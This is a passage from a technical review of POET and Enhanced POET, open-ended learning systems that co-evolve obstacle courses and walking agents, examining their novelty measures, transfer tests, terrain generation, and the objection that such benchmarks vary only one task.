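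Besides stopping skills from moving between courses, disabling transfers saved a great deal of computation and changed the noise in training. If both versions ran for the same number of iterations, the version with transfers therefore had considerably more simulated practice. If a successful transfer resets the noise about every 50 iterations, the noise shrinks by only about 5% between resets. Without transfers, it reaches its minimum in about the time POET needed, on average, to solve an extremely challenging course. Some of the benefit that Wang and colleagues attribute to stepping stones may come from the constant exploration that noise resets allow. They could have checked by disabling transfers while still resetting the noise at regular intervals, but they report no such run.

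*Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020), in which outside researchers adapted POET to simple video games, cautions that POET's dynamics were still largely unknown because there had been so few experiments. Two years later, Dharna and colleagues still thought little was known about how transfer helps such systems.

### How many skills?

The experiments show more about curricula than about the range of skills the walkers acquire, because difficulty class, distance and coverage are all calculated from a course's settings. If two walkers crossed very different courses with the same gait, the result would still count as varied on all three measures.

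Wang and colleagues infer variety in the walkers from variety in the courses. In the second of the main runs, one solved course had uniformly wide gaps and high stumps on very rough ground, another had gaps of many widths but trivial stumps, and a third had stumps of many heights but only small gaps. They argue that such different courses give the walkers different experience, so the walkers learn different gaits. The behaviours they describe fit this. Some walkers get over wide gaps, one goes down stairs with huge steps, and another learned to jump stumps after a period of crouching. But these are selected examples, and nobody counted how many distinct gaits a population contained at one time. Transfers may reduce that number, because each one replaces a course's walker with a relative of a walker from another course. After iteration 1,175, for example, the flat course and the stumpy course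 derived from it both had upright walkers descended from the same agent.

The mixed courses provide better evidence that one walker can learn several skills, though the range is narrow. A course with wide gaps, high stumps and very rough ground can require a walker to leap, step high and recover its balance, and a single small network has to produce all of these movements in response to the rangefinder readings.

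*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), which trains a single policy on courses of the same kind, points out that POET fixes the random seed and so solves only one level for each choice of settings. POET's agents may therefore overfit, learning the peculiarities of that one level rather than skills that carry over to others. A walker without memory or coordinates can't memorise the order of the obstacles, but it can adapt its stride to the exact gaps and stumps it meets on every attempt. So the claim that a walker handles gaps "up to 6.0" covers only the handful of gaps on one course.

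The 2019 paper doesn't report how each walker performs on the other walkers' courses. Wang and colleagues published such a comparison in 2020, for the first 80 courses that one run created and solved, and found that the walkers were specialists. They generally did poorly on courses created long after their own, as expected, but they also had only limited success on earlier courses, which are often easier. This could mean that the courses demand different skills, or that each network has overfitted to its own course. Telling these apart would require testing a walker on new courses generated with the same settings as its own course but different seeds. If it failed on those too, the cause would be overfitting, because the obstacles would be of the same kinds and sizes.

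## Enhanced POET: a richer terrain and a measure of novelty

In a comparison that Wang and colleagues published in 2020, the first version of POET ran for about 20,000 iterations before it stopped producing courses that were both new to its agents and solvable. The main runs of 2019 lasted 25,200 iterations, so they had probably used up most of what the encoding could offer. Stumps varied only in height, and gaps only in width. Once a run had worked through the useful combinations of stump height, gap width and roughness, a further mutation tended to produce either a course that some agent could already cross or one that no agent could learn.

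Adding more types of obstacle by hand would only postpone this. But a richer way of drawing terrain was hard to add, because POET used the same few numbers to build each course and to measure how far it was from earlier ones. In 2019 Wang and colleagues had counted this as an advantage, since nobody needed to devise a separate description of how a course behaves, but it also meant that any new encoding would need its own hand-made measure of distance.

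Enhanced POET separates measuring novelty from generating terrain. It judges how novel a course is by how agents perform on it, so an evolving neural network can draw the ground. It also uses a stricter test for transfers and tracks a run's progress with a running count of new courses. The walker's body, reward and small neural network are unchanged.

### Describing a course by how it ranks the agents

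The new novelty measure is called "Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization" (PATA-EC), where "environment" means a single course. It is based on the idea that a course probably poses a new challenge if it ranks the agents in an order that no earlier course produced.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Every agent attempts the course, including the retired agents in the archive.
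2. POET clips the scores, so that anything below a lower limit becomes that limit and anything above an upper limit becomes the upper one. Differences between agents that fail outright, or between agents that have already mastered the course, then stop counting.
3. It replaces the scores with ranks, from 0 for the worst agent to n − 1 for the best of n agents.
4. It rescales each rank to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, as rank/(n − 1) − 0.5. The resulting list of numbers, one per agent, describes the course.
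5. POET calculates novelty from these lists as it did from the old settings, by the average distance to the five nearest.

An invented example with five agents, A to E, and three terrains shows how this works. Agent E walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it over stumps. Wang and colleagues use a similar walker to explain the idea. The limits are 50 and 300, borrowed from POET's filter for new courses.

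| Agent | Flat ground | Low hills | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310, clipped to 300 | 240 | 20, clipped to 50 |
| B | 290 | 215 | 130 |
| C | 270 | 190 | 90 |
| D | 250 | 150 | 180 |
| E | 220 | 110 | 240 |

With five agents, the rescaled ranks are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5:

| Agent | Flat ground | Low hills | Stumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
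| D | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| E | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The hills cost every agent between 70 and 110 points, but the order stays the same, so the first two columns are identical and the distance between them is 0. If flat ground is the only course so far, the hills count as nothing new. The stumps differ from flat ground by 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in the five rows, so their distance is

√(1 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.25 + 1) = √2.375, or about 1.54.

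The largest distance possible with five agents, when the order reverses completely, is about 1.58.

The old measure would have ranked these terrains differently. Suppose the hills have a roughness of 2.0 and the stumps range from 1.0 to 1.6 in height. The hills are then 2.0 from flat ground and the stumps are √(1.0² + 1.6²), or about 1.9, from it, so POET would have ranked the hills higher.

In a real run, averaging over five neighbours makes the measure less strict. A course that exactly repeats the ranking of one earlier course, but lies at a distance of 1 from its next four neighbours, still gets a novelty of 0.8. Its novelty is zero only if five earlier courses already produced the same ranking.

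Wang and colleagues compared PATA-EC with the hand-made distance in the original POET, using the stumps and gaps for which that distance was designed. POET reached the same diversity and difficulty with both measures, but needed 82.4% more computation, counted in training steps, with PATA-EC. The test favours the hand-made distance, because the difficulty classes use the same obstacle settings that it compares. The increase is modest for a measure that works with any way of building courses. Part of this extra computation grows with the run, because PATA-EC adds attempts by every archived agent to those that POET already makes with current agents when it looks for transfers.

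### Does a new ranking show a new skill?

PATA-EC takes its notion of telling agents apart from earlier work on coevolution. In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003), De Jong and Pollack considered a population of learners and a population of tests that evolve together. Each learner has one or more abilities that cannot be observed directly. If G(a, e) is the result of learner a on test e, then e distinguishes a from b when G(a, e) > G(b, e). De Jong and Pollack assume that some test distinguishes a from b exactly when a is better than b in at least one ability. They then prove that if a set of tests makes every possible distinction among the learners, comparing learners on those tests gives the same results as comparing their abilities directly.

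Their assumption implies that two walkers can rank in opposite orders on different courses only if they differ in at least two abilities. If walker a does better than b on one course and b does better than a on another, each must be better than the other in some ability, and these can't be the same ability.

This gives PATA-EC a firmer basis than the old distance between settings, but the abilities may be much narrower than the word "skill" suggests. For example, one walker might take short, efficient strides and another long leaps. On narrow gaps the first scores higher, because the leaps waste motor torque, which the reward formula penalizes. On wide gaps the first walker falls in, so the order reverses although only the gap width has changed. By the argument above, crossing narrow gaps efficiently and crossing wide gaps at all are two abilities, but few people would call them two different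 tasks. Similarly, the walker with the raised leg goes from last to first as stumps rise from nothing to a great height, although only the stump height changes.

De Jong and Pollack could check their method because they had chosen the hidden abilities themselves. Their learners were lists of numbers, and in one experiment with two abilities, the tests evolved until they approximately identified both. Nobody has a list of the hidden abilities for walkers, so the same check isn't possible.

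PATA-EC can also count a course as novel when no two agents swap places in the ranking. Suppose five walkers all score above 300 on an easy course, so clipping makes their scores equal. A harder version of the same course separates their scores, so it gets a different description even if it only requires more of the same ability. The number of possible rankings hardly limits this, since five agents can finish in 120 different orders and ten in more than 3.6 million. A run could therefore keep finding new rankings among courses that a person would consider much alike.

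The opposite error is also possible. A terrain might require a movement that no walker has made before without changing the walkers' current ranking, because those that do best on other terrains also do best on this one. In the example, if walkers could cross the low hills only by shifting the hull in a new way, PATA-EC would still give the hills a distance of 0 from flat ground.

Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, make a related criticism. They point out that PATA-EC needs a whole population of trained agents, costs a great deal to compute, and never checks whether a course leads an agent into situations it has rarely met. Their alternative records the states an agent has been in and the actions it took there, and fits a probability model p to this record. A new course then has

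novelty = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + … + log p(xₙ)]

where x₁ to xₙ are the pairs of state and action that the agent goes through on the course. Unlikely pairs give a high value. A walker that falls off a cliff for the first time would meet unfamiliar speeds, so the course would count as novel whatever happened to the ranking. But a wider gap also means a longer flight and a harder landing than before, so this measure doesn't separate a new kind of movement from a larger version of an old one either.

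### A stricter test for transfers

To prevent replacements due more to luck than to skill, Enhanced POET requires every visitor to pass two tests. The visitor first attempts the course without training, and its score must exceed the highest of the resident's five most recent scores. If it passes, it gets one training step on the course, and its new score must exceed the same threshold. If several visitors pass both tests, the one with the best score after training replaces the resident.

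Suppose a resident's last five scores are 228, 241, 219, 236 and 230. Under the old rule, a visitor that scores 238 could have taken over because it beats the latest score, 230. Under the new rule it has to beat the highest of the five, 241, so POET rejects it without using 512 attempts to train it.

On the old obstacles, the new transfer test let POET match its earlier results with 79.7% of the computation. The replacement rate fell to about 22%, close to the 17.9% of the Innovation Engine, which the Enhanced POET paper treats as an example of healthy goal-switching. Removing the training step from the test altogether gave poor results, so some transferred agents need a little training before they perform well in a new environment.

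If the effects of the two changes multiplied, POET with both would need about 45% more computation than the original on the old obstacles (1.824 × 0.797 ≈ 1.45). The changes may work better together, though, because PATA-EC depends on agents that behave differently from one another. Frequent replacement fills the population with copies of a few successful agents, and the new test slows this down.

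### Terrain drawn by a network

The third change replaces the list of obstacle settings with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a horizontal position x and returns the height of the ground there. Software runs the CPPN at every position along the course and connects the heights to form the terrain. A separate network controls the walker.

Each node in the network applies one of five functions: identity (which leaves its input unchanged), sine, sigmoid, square or hyperbolic tangent. At the start there are no nodes between input and output, so the height is y = f(wx + b), where f is one of the five functions, w is a weight and b is a constant. The identity function gives a straight slope, and the sine function gives regular waves. The NEAT algorithm (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) then mutates the network by changing its weights and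 constants and by adding or removing nodes and connections. Each mutation has a 10% chance of adding a node and a 7.5% chance of deleting one, so networks tend to grow slowly.

One extra node can change the terrain greatly. If a squaring node comes before the sine, the height might be y = sin(0.1x²). The steepest slope near position x is then about 0.2x, so the ground changes from broad swells with slopes of at most 0.2 at x = 1 to ridges ten times as steep by x = 10. Varying gap widths and stump heights cannot produce such a course.

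Wang and colleagues explain in their post on Uber's website that the old way of comparing courses doesn't work here, because a network's parameters no longer describe the terrain directly. The networks for sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) have different constants but produce the same terrain. Networks can also have different numbers of nodes, which makes their lists of weights different lengths. PATA-EC avoids these problems because it needs only the agents' scores.

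Wang and colleagues write that such networks can in theory express any landscape at any resolution. This is true if a landscape means a height for every position. A network with one input and one output gives the ground one height at each x, so it can't draw an overhang, a tunnel or a low ceiling, or add moving objects. Using these networks goes beyond parametric variation in one respect, since their structure can change as well as their weights. But the body, the physics and the reward are the same on every course, so critics can still describe these landscapes as versions of one task.

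### Counting courses that were new and then solved

A process without a fixed goal has no finishing line by which to judge it. Wang and colleagues propose to count its output instead, with the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When POET creates it, it must be neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every agent that the run has produced so far, including retired ones.
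- Some agent in the run must eventually solve it.

The first condition excludes courses that an earlier agent could already cross comfortably, even if that agent has since left the population. The second excludes impossible courses, which are easy to generate. A rising count means that the run is still producing courses its earlier agents couldn't cross easily, and that its later agents are still learning to cross them.

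The two conditions check less than the word "novel" in the name suggests, since neither uses the PATA-EC distance. A generator that widened a single gap a little at a time would add one to the count at every step for as long as the walker could learn to jump further. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) object in *OMNI-EPIC* that ANNECS doesn't measure how interesting a new task is. They add a third condition, that a language model must judge the task interesting compared with those already solved. This makes the count depend on a model's judgment, but the original conditions would count a long series of near-copies.

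### What the runs produced

An Enhanced POET run had 40 active courses, twice as many as in 2019, and lasted 60,000 iterations. It took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or roughly 216,000 core-hours, three and a half times as many as a run in the first paper.

At first the original POET and Enhanced POET accumulated new solved courses at about the same speed. The original levelled off after some 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line until the end of the runs, slowing slightly after 30,000. These are medians over five runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to difficulty, because agents on harder courses need more training before those courses are allowed to produce new ones. They don't show the data behind this explanation.

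The comparison changes the terrain and the algorithm together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The team credits the new terrain with most of the difference in how long each version kept producing new challenges, and its earlier tests support this. On the old obstacles, the new novelty measure and transfer test changed how much computation POET needed to reach a given level of difficulty, but the team doesn't report that they enabled it to reach harder levels.

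Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) independently reran the experiment with 20 active courses and two random seeds in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*. The count's growth slowed earlier, after about 13,000 iterations, and they attributed this to the fixed size of the walker's network.

The courses look far more varied than before. They include steep drops and slopes as well as jagged ground, with large and small features mixed on the same course. The paper's 12 examples were chosen to show the widest spread in a run, starting with flat ground and repeatedly adding the solved course furthest, by PATA-EC distance, from its nearest neighbour in the selection. A random dozen would probably look more alike.

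Wang and colleagues also drew the family tree of the first 100 courses of a run. It has several deep branches, each with smaller branches of its own, like a tree of living species. In most computer simulations of evolution, one successful type displaces all the others and leaves a single long trunk. The tree is evidence of lasting variety among the courses, but part of that variety follows from POET's design. POET retires courses by age, so one family of courses can't displace another by being better.

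Most successful transfers in that tree were between neighbouring courses, but some agents moved to distant branches. These distant transfers would justify keeping so many lines of descent, since an ordered sequence of similar courses would have missed them.

### Fifteen courses for the control runs

The team then tested again whether the courses could be solved without POET. They chose 15 target courses, three from each of five runs. The three came from the first, middle and last 10% of courses that the run solved, and each had the lowest starting score in its group, which the team took as a sign of difficulty.

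The control runs trained walkers on these targets with either evolution strategies, as in POET, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a widely used method that learns from the reward at each step of an attempt, whereas evolution strategies use only the final score. Each algorithm trained walkers both directly on the target and through a curriculum. The curriculum multiplies all the heights on the course by a factor that starts at 0, which makes the ground flat, and rises by 0.02 whenever the walker scores 200, so the course reaches full height after 50 increases. Five random starts for every combination of target, algorithm and training method gave 300 control runs. Each run had as much simulated time as POET had spent on the target, its ancestors and the transfer attempts into them.

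Both algorithms solved targets from the early part of a run, and some from the middle. Neither solved the late ones, with or without the curriculum, although POET had solved all 15.

This is a better control than the direct-path curriculum of 2019. Its steps are small, so a walker is less likely to face a sudden jump in difficulty. The team also tuned PPO's settings on three of the target courses, which gives that control a slight advantage. It is still a fixed sequence, and the late group has only five courses. The result supports the claim that POET's branching search finds solutions that simple training and one sensible curriculum miss. Wang and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they write that there seems to be "no other viable method" to learn such skills from scratch, because they tried only these two approaches.

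### Specialists, and the end of obstacle courses

The clearest evidence about the agents comes from the 2020 comparison, which showed that they were specialists. Each of 80 agents attempted the same 80 courses, producing a matrix of 6,400 scores with agents as rows and courses as columns, both in order of creation. The team divided each score by 230, the score needed to solve a course, and clipped the result to between 0 and 1.

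The diagonal, where each agent meets its own course, is 1 throughout. Most cells above the diagonal, where agents meet later courses, are at or near 0, with slight success close to the diagonal. The weak results on earlier courses are below the diagonal.

The weak lower half of the matrix counts against the idea that the agents differ only in how far they have advanced along a single scale of difficulty. If later courses were just harder versions of earlier ones and skill accumulated, that half would be mostly dark, because an agent that can cross a tall ridge would also cross a low one. The matrix does not show whether the courses call for different movements or each agent has overfitted to its own. A course drawn by a network has no random seed to vary, but a researcher could stretch the terrain by a few per cent, or shift it by half a stride, and run the same agent again. Failure on the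 altered course would point to overfitting.

Whether agents are narrowly tuned to their own courses affects both new measurements. If they are, two nearly identical courses can produce quite different rankings of agents, because the agent that trained on each course comes first there. PATA-EC would then partly reflect where agents trained, as well as what the terrain requires. ANNECS would also rise more easily, because a course counts as new if no earlier agent finds it too easy, and narrow specialists find almost every unfamiliar course hard. A single agent that combined their abilities might cross many of those courses at the first attempt, which would lower the count.

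Nasir and colleagues ran a similar test on 80 courses and found that agents from late in a run handled unfamiliar terrain better than early ones. The effect was weaker for unmodified Enhanced POET than for their best variant, which lets the walkers' networks grow. Some general ability may therefore build up over a long run, but the 2020 matrix would show little of it because it covers only the first 80 courses.

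The agents move in more varied ways than those of 2019, at least in the examples that Wang and colleagues describe. Some walkers cross very rough ground, some alternate their legs efficiently on the flat, and some brace for landing after a long fall. Bracing is the most convincing example of a distinct skill, because a walker can't do it by taking a longer or higher step. But the team selected these examples too, and didn't measure how many distinct ways of moving a population contained.

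Wang and colleagues expect that in so simple a world, nothing new will eventually remain that the walker could physically cross. The count of new courses will then level off, and the idea of obstacle courses will "succumb to its own finitude". They attribute this limit to the domain and regard the algorithm as arguably unbounded, able to continue in any world that offers more to discover. The 2020 experiments don't test the claim about the algorithm, because in every run the same two-legged robot crossed a strip of ground from left to right.

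## The objection that these benchmarks vary one task

Every course in both POET papers gives the same walker the same reward for travelling from left to right. Some researchers conclude that a benchmark of this kind contains one task in many versions, however many levels it generates. Applied to POET, the argument is:

1. The encoding changes only the ground. The walker's body, the physics, the sensors and the reward formula are the same on every course.
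2. Walkers learn only what some course requires of them.
3. All the courses that the encoding can produce require one kind of skill, which is moving to the right over uneven ground.
4. So more courses do not mean more tasks.

This argument combines points from several papers, most of them about other benchmarks, and not all of their authors would accept its conclusion.

### Versions of the objection

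Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, criticised the usual benchmarks for meta-learning, which means training an agent on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. One popular benchmark counted each running direction of a simulated legged robot as a separate task. Yu and colleagues accepted that these are technically different tasks, but called the variation between them parametric. Changing the puck's position in "reach the puck" is also parametric variation, whereas they thought no continuous setting could describe the difference between "reach the puck" and "open the window". They considered it unreasonable to expect an agent trained on variations of one control problem to quickly learn a quite different one, such as opening a door when it has never encountered one.

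In the same year, Wang and colleagues proposed using POET for this purpose. They noted that meta-learning needs different tasks, which people normally have to design, and suggested that POET could provide them by creating entirely new environments. By Yu and colleagues' standard, courses that differ only in a few numbers would be much too narrow a set of tasks.

In *OPEn*, Gan, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) extended the objection to generated game levels, writing that families of environments typically still centre on one "meta-task", such as navigating mazes or killing enemies in a platform game. On this view, POET's meta-task is crossing terrain.

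*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) argues that a simulator that implements only "a single task or small variations thereof" won't produce agents that can handle the countless tasks that matter for general intelligence. It separately argues that any simulator with a fixed set of adjustable settings covers a limited domain, so learning in it eventually levels off, even if those settings span a vast range of tasks.

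Hughes and colleagues argue that POET's key limitation is its environment encoding, and they expect POET to plateau once its agent can solve every possible terrain. *SPADE* (2026), which describes a system in which a model writes its own training environments, repeats the point to argue for an unbounded space of environments.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit recent version of this objection in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, which is mainly about language-model agents that use software tools. They argue that more experience and more goals in a fixed world mainly improve an agent's competence in that world, and that an agent needs practice in worlds with different rules to cope when the rules change.

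The practice they criticise continues. The method in *TRACED* (2025) designs walker levels by starting from plain ground, adding pits, then making the ground rougher, and finally adding stairs and stumps and making them bigger. POET's encoding had the same four kinds of obstacle in 2019.

### Does a fixed world mean one task?

POET changes only the terrain, as the objection assumes. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019 and suggested that a later version could also encode the reward function and evolve it with the terrain.

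A benchmark with a fixed body, physics and set of sensors can still contain many tasks. Meta-World's 50 tasks all use the same simulated arm at the same table, with 39 numbers as input and four as output. Even their reward functions share a structure, with parts for reaching, grasping and placing an object. *RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) has 100 tasks for a single arm, all with the same reward of +1 on completion. Only the condition for completion differs. One task ends when the arm is holding a saucepan lid clear of the pan, another when there is a tray in the oven.

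Yu and colleagues would therefore object to POET's fixed goal, and not to its fixed body and physics. However, a single goal can require different abilities. Someone who wants to get home may have to swim across a river one day and pick a lock the next. Wang and colleagues make a similar point with an example from evolution, in which the giraffe and the caterpillar are both solutions to the problem of eating leaves. POET's reward leaves the walker almost free to choose how it moves. Whether its courses require such different abilities depends on what the terrain can demand of the walker.

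### Does the encoding limit what agents learn?

POET's results support the claim about limits. The number of new courses it solved levelled off with the original obstacles, but not when a neural network generated the terrain.

But a limit on learning is different from a lack of variety. An agent that mastered all 50 tasks in Meta-World would have nothing left to learn there either, while a single game can keep an agent learning for a very long time. Hughes and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo. Go has one board, one set of rules and one goal, yet AlphaGo kept finding strategies that could beat people who had studied its earlier play. They count it as open-ended but narrow, because mastering Go doesn't lead to new science. Go can keep an agent learning because each improvement in one player makes the game harder for the other. A gap 4.0 wide doesn't get harder as more walkers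 learn to cross it, so POET needs new ground to keep its agents learning.

Agents also learn behaviours that no level requires. Salimans and colleagues' humanoids, for example, learned to walk sideways and backward. The limit therefore applies only to the skills that levels reliably teach.

### Do all the courses require one kind of skill?

The objection depends mostly on the claim that every course requires the same kind of skill. Hughes and colleagues assume the opposite. They consider POET open-ended for a person trying to predict the features of its courses, "or equivalently the skills the paired agents possess". If the objection is right, the features and the skills are not equivalent, because the courses' features can vary endlessly while the kind of skill stays the same.

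In 2020, Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that POET wanders almost at random. They answered that the walkers' gaits show "genuinely meaningful" skills, such as bracing for a landing. This is a good answer to the charge of aimlessness, but a critic could accept that the skills are real and still say they are all forms of walking.

Their other reply is that a course on which the agents rank in a new order probably "poses a qualitatively new kind of challenge". But changing only the width of a gap can reverse a ranking, so the new challenge may be only to take longer strides.

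Yu and colleagues offer the critics a sharper criterion, under which two tasks differ in kind if continuous settings cannot describe the difference between them. By that standard, POET's courses are all of one kind, since a series of small changes to a few numbers can turn any course into any other. The criterion has two weaknesses.

A smooth change in a level can cause an abrupt change in the best behaviour. A walker can step across a gap until the gap is wider than its legs can reach, and then it has to jump and absorb the landing. People on a treadmill that speeds up smoothly switch from walking to running at about two metres per second. Running speed is one of Yu and colleagues' own examples of narrow variation. So parametric variation in the levels can change the kind of movement as well as its size.

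The other weakness is that a programmer can often find a continuous setting that links two separate tasks. Meta-World treats opening a door and opening a drawer as separate tasks, because a door turns on a hinge and a drawer slides. But a generator could vary the distance from handle to hinge. With the hinge 0.6 metres away, pulling the handle 30 centimetres along its arc takes it about 7 centimetres off a straight line. With the hinge 30 metres away, the deviation is 1.5 millimetres, and the door behaves like a drawer. This setting would make the two tasks parametric variations of one, though the original door and drawer would be unchanged. Yu and colleagues themselves note that closing a drawer and pushing a block can be nearly the same task for some positions of the objects.

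James and colleagues doubted that any precise criterion could separate tasks from variations of a task. Picking up an apple and picking up a banana might be two tasks, they wrote, or two cases of a single task, "pick up the X". By their convention, a task has variations, which usually change the target objects or their colours, and each variation has endless episodes, which change positions. POET's obstacle settings would then be variations and its random seeds would be episodes, all within one task, but this classification is not evidence about what the agents learn.

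*Trace* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pictures, has a more principled rule, under which two questions are different tasks if computing their answers takes different operations or if they concern different kinds of picture. Asking for the smallest value in a box plot instead of the largest only changes an argument of the same computation, so it's the same task. Changing how a counting question combines two sets of objects makes a new task. This rule avoids both counting every small change as a new task and merging questions that need different reasoning.

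The rule works because the benchmark's designers wrote the program that computes each answer, so they can see when the computation changes. Nobody has written such a program for jumping over a gap, so with a walker, researchers have to infer the "computation" from what trained agents do.

### One large environment with an index

The strongest reply to the objection is that the number of environments, and with it the number of tasks, depends on how somebody writes them down. Jiang and colleagues give the construction in a footnote. Number the environments 1, 2, 3 and so on, and include the number in the state. If environment i has dynamics Pᵢ and reward Rᵢ, the combined environment has

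P((i, s′) | (i, s), a) = Pᵢ(s′ | s, a)

R((i, s), a) = Rᵢ(s, a)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The index i stays the same throughout an attempt, and each attempt begins by choosing an index. Apart from the practical work of giving all the environments a common format for observations and actions, nothing restricts what goes in. Chess, driving and POET's courses become a single environment with a single reward function.

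Any collection of tasks can be described as one environment with one reward, so if that description is an objection to POET, it is an objection to every such collection. A single environment can also be divided into many. Someone could treat every starting position in chess as a separate environment and claim thousands. Meta-tasks can be defined just as loosely. Gan and colleagues designed their sandbox to have no task, with objects that an agent may push around for no reward, and then described its "implicit meta-task" as learning how a physical world works. At that level of generality, nearly every robotics benchmark has a single meta-task.

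Jiang and colleagues still speak of a space of many environments because the problem divides naturally into parts, and they don't use the construction to defend fixed simulators. A critic could respond that some collections divide into parts much more than others. A programmer needs two sets of rules to describe chess and driving together, but only one program and a few numbers to describe all of POET's 2019 courses. There are 123,201 possible settings for stumps and gaps, so 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them. The critic can then restate the objection as a claim that each new course adds very little to the description of the old ones.

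This version of the objection is harder to dismiss, but it relies on the wrong measure. Zhang and colleagues consider an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it, and judge it impractical because program length depends heavily on the programming language and its libraries. Even a perfect measure of length wouldn't measure skill. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people spend their lives learning to play it. A program can also be long because it is full of decorative detail, which may require nothing new of an agent.

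Whether a policy trained on some levels can handle others, and how much practice that took, doesn't depend on how the levels are described or numbered. Jiang and colleagues likewise compare agents by what they can do. Relative to an agreed set of tasks, they call agent A more general than agent B if A reaches a pass mark on more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every task B passes. A can then do everything B can, so splitting a task into finer ones can't make B the more general agent. When two of POET's specialists can each cross a course the other can't, neither is more general than the other.

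### Scaling trajectories, tasks and environments

Zhang and colleagues try to replace vague talk of "more environments" by distinguishing three things a designer can add: environments, tasks and trajectories. They define an environment as a set of executable rules: the possible states, the available actions, the dynamics, the observations and how the agent receives them, and feedback such as scores. A task is something to achieve under those rules, with a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a check for success. A trajectory is the record of one attempt.

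| What the designer adds | What changes | An example for the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | Only the amount or quality of experience | Record another thousand attempts at the same course |
| Tasks | Goals, constraints or starting conditions | Require the walker to stop at a flag |
| Environments | Actions, dynamics, observations or feedback | Lower gravity, or remove the rangefinder |

A new environment changes the rules for how observations and feedback follow from the agent's actions, while a new task leaves them unchanged. When a method produces both, Zhang and colleagues classify it by its main product and then check whether the rules changed. For example, they count the Infinite Web system as adding tasks because it only ensures that the parts of a web interface needed for particular tasks work. To count as adding environments, a method has to produce a reusable world with changed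 rules.

Whether POET adds tasks or environments depends on how we classify the ground. If the ground is part of the starting conditions, the physics is the same on every course and POET adds tasks. If the ground is part of the dynamics, which determine what happens when a foot comes down at a given spot, POET adds environments. This is a small example of the index construction, with the shape of the ground as the index. Zhang and colleagues would probably group the courses together, because they describe layout changes that preserve the core rules as variants in the neighbourhood of one environment.

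They support their case for adding environments with an argument, not a training experiment. They point out that training on tasks in one environment optimises the return there, while training across environments optimises the average return over all of them, and that the two goals differ whenever the environments affect the return differently. That is correct, but it shows only that an agent can do well in one environment and badly in another, not that practice in many environments teaches it to adapt to a new one. They also largely agree with critics that adding goals may be enough when an agent will always work under the same rules.

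### How far apart are two terrains?

Zhang and colleagues also want a new environment to differ in a way that matters to the agent, so they define a behavioural distance between two environments E and E′:

d(E, E′; H, Π) = the largest value, over all policies π in Π, of D( P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E), P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E′) )

Each z is one step of an attempt, made up of an observation, an action and the feedback. P is the probability of a sequence of H such steps when policy π acts in the environment. D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and Zhang and colleagues leave open which measure to use. Π is a set of probing policies. The distance is the biggest difference that any of these policies can expose in H steps. If it is zero, the agent can't tell the environments apart with those probes, even if their code differs.

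Suppose two courses differ only in the width of one gap, which is 4.0 in one and 4.4 in the other, a difference of one POET mutation. Suppose also that the simulation has no randomness and that D is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. When a probing walker approaches the gap, its rangefinder gives a different reading for the far edge on each course. The two records are therefore certain to differ, so D is 1, its maximum.

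The distance is also 1 between gaps of 4.0 and 10.0, between gaps of 4.0 and 4.01, and between any of these courses and a completely different game. With this choice of D, any two terrains that the sensors can distinguish are at distance 1. If H is too small for any walker to get near the gap, the distance between any two gap widths is 0.

A less sensitive D doesn't fix this by itself, because the distance between two courses is the largest D over all walkers, so it always comes from the walker most sensitive to the difference. Let D be the difference in average score, and suppose a walker scores 300 if it crosses the course and −25 if it falls into the gap. A walker that can jump 4.2 crosses a gap of 4.0 but falls into a gap of 4.4, so the distance between those two courses is 325. The distance between gaps of 4.0 and 10.0 is also 325, because no walker's average scores can differ by more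 than that.

Averaging over the probing walkers helps more. If ten walkers can jump gaps of up to 1, 2, 3, and so on to 10, only the walker that can jump 4 gets a different result on gaps of 4.0 and 4.4, so the average difference is 32.5. The five walkers that can jump 4 to 8 get different results on gaps of 4.0 and 9.0, so the average difference is 162.5. The measure now grows with the size of the change. But a tall stump that stopped five of the ten walkers would also give 162.5, so the average still doesn't distinguish a larger obstacle from a different kind of obstacle. Looking at which walkers fail might distinguish them, and PATA-EC uses similar information.

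The formula can also miss differences. Suppose a designer rewards the walker for going left instead of right along the same flat ground. If the reward belongs to the task, the environment's observations and feedback don't change, so the distance is 0 even though the walker now has to learn to walk backwards. If the reward is part of the feedback, the distance is 1 under total variation. Zhang and colleagues' definitions allow either reading, because they list scores as a possible kind of feedback but put the check for success in the task.

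The distance helps identify a generator that rewrites its code without changing anything the agent can detect. But it separates terrains far too readily to be a good way of counting tasks.

### Three tests for the later systems

Since no count of tasks is independent of the description, the systems that followed POET are better judged on three questions:

- What varies between levels, and what stays fixed?
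- Can one policy handle all the levels?
- Do skills learned on the levels help with tasks of another kind?

Readers can usually learn from a system's documentation whether the layout, goal, physics, sensors, actions or body varies between levels. In POET, only the layout does. Knowing what varies shows how levels can differ, but not how much they do. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026), a review of benchmarks in which an agent learns tasks one after another, likewise says that stating how the tasks were constructed constrains the kind of relatedness between them "without providing a magnitude".

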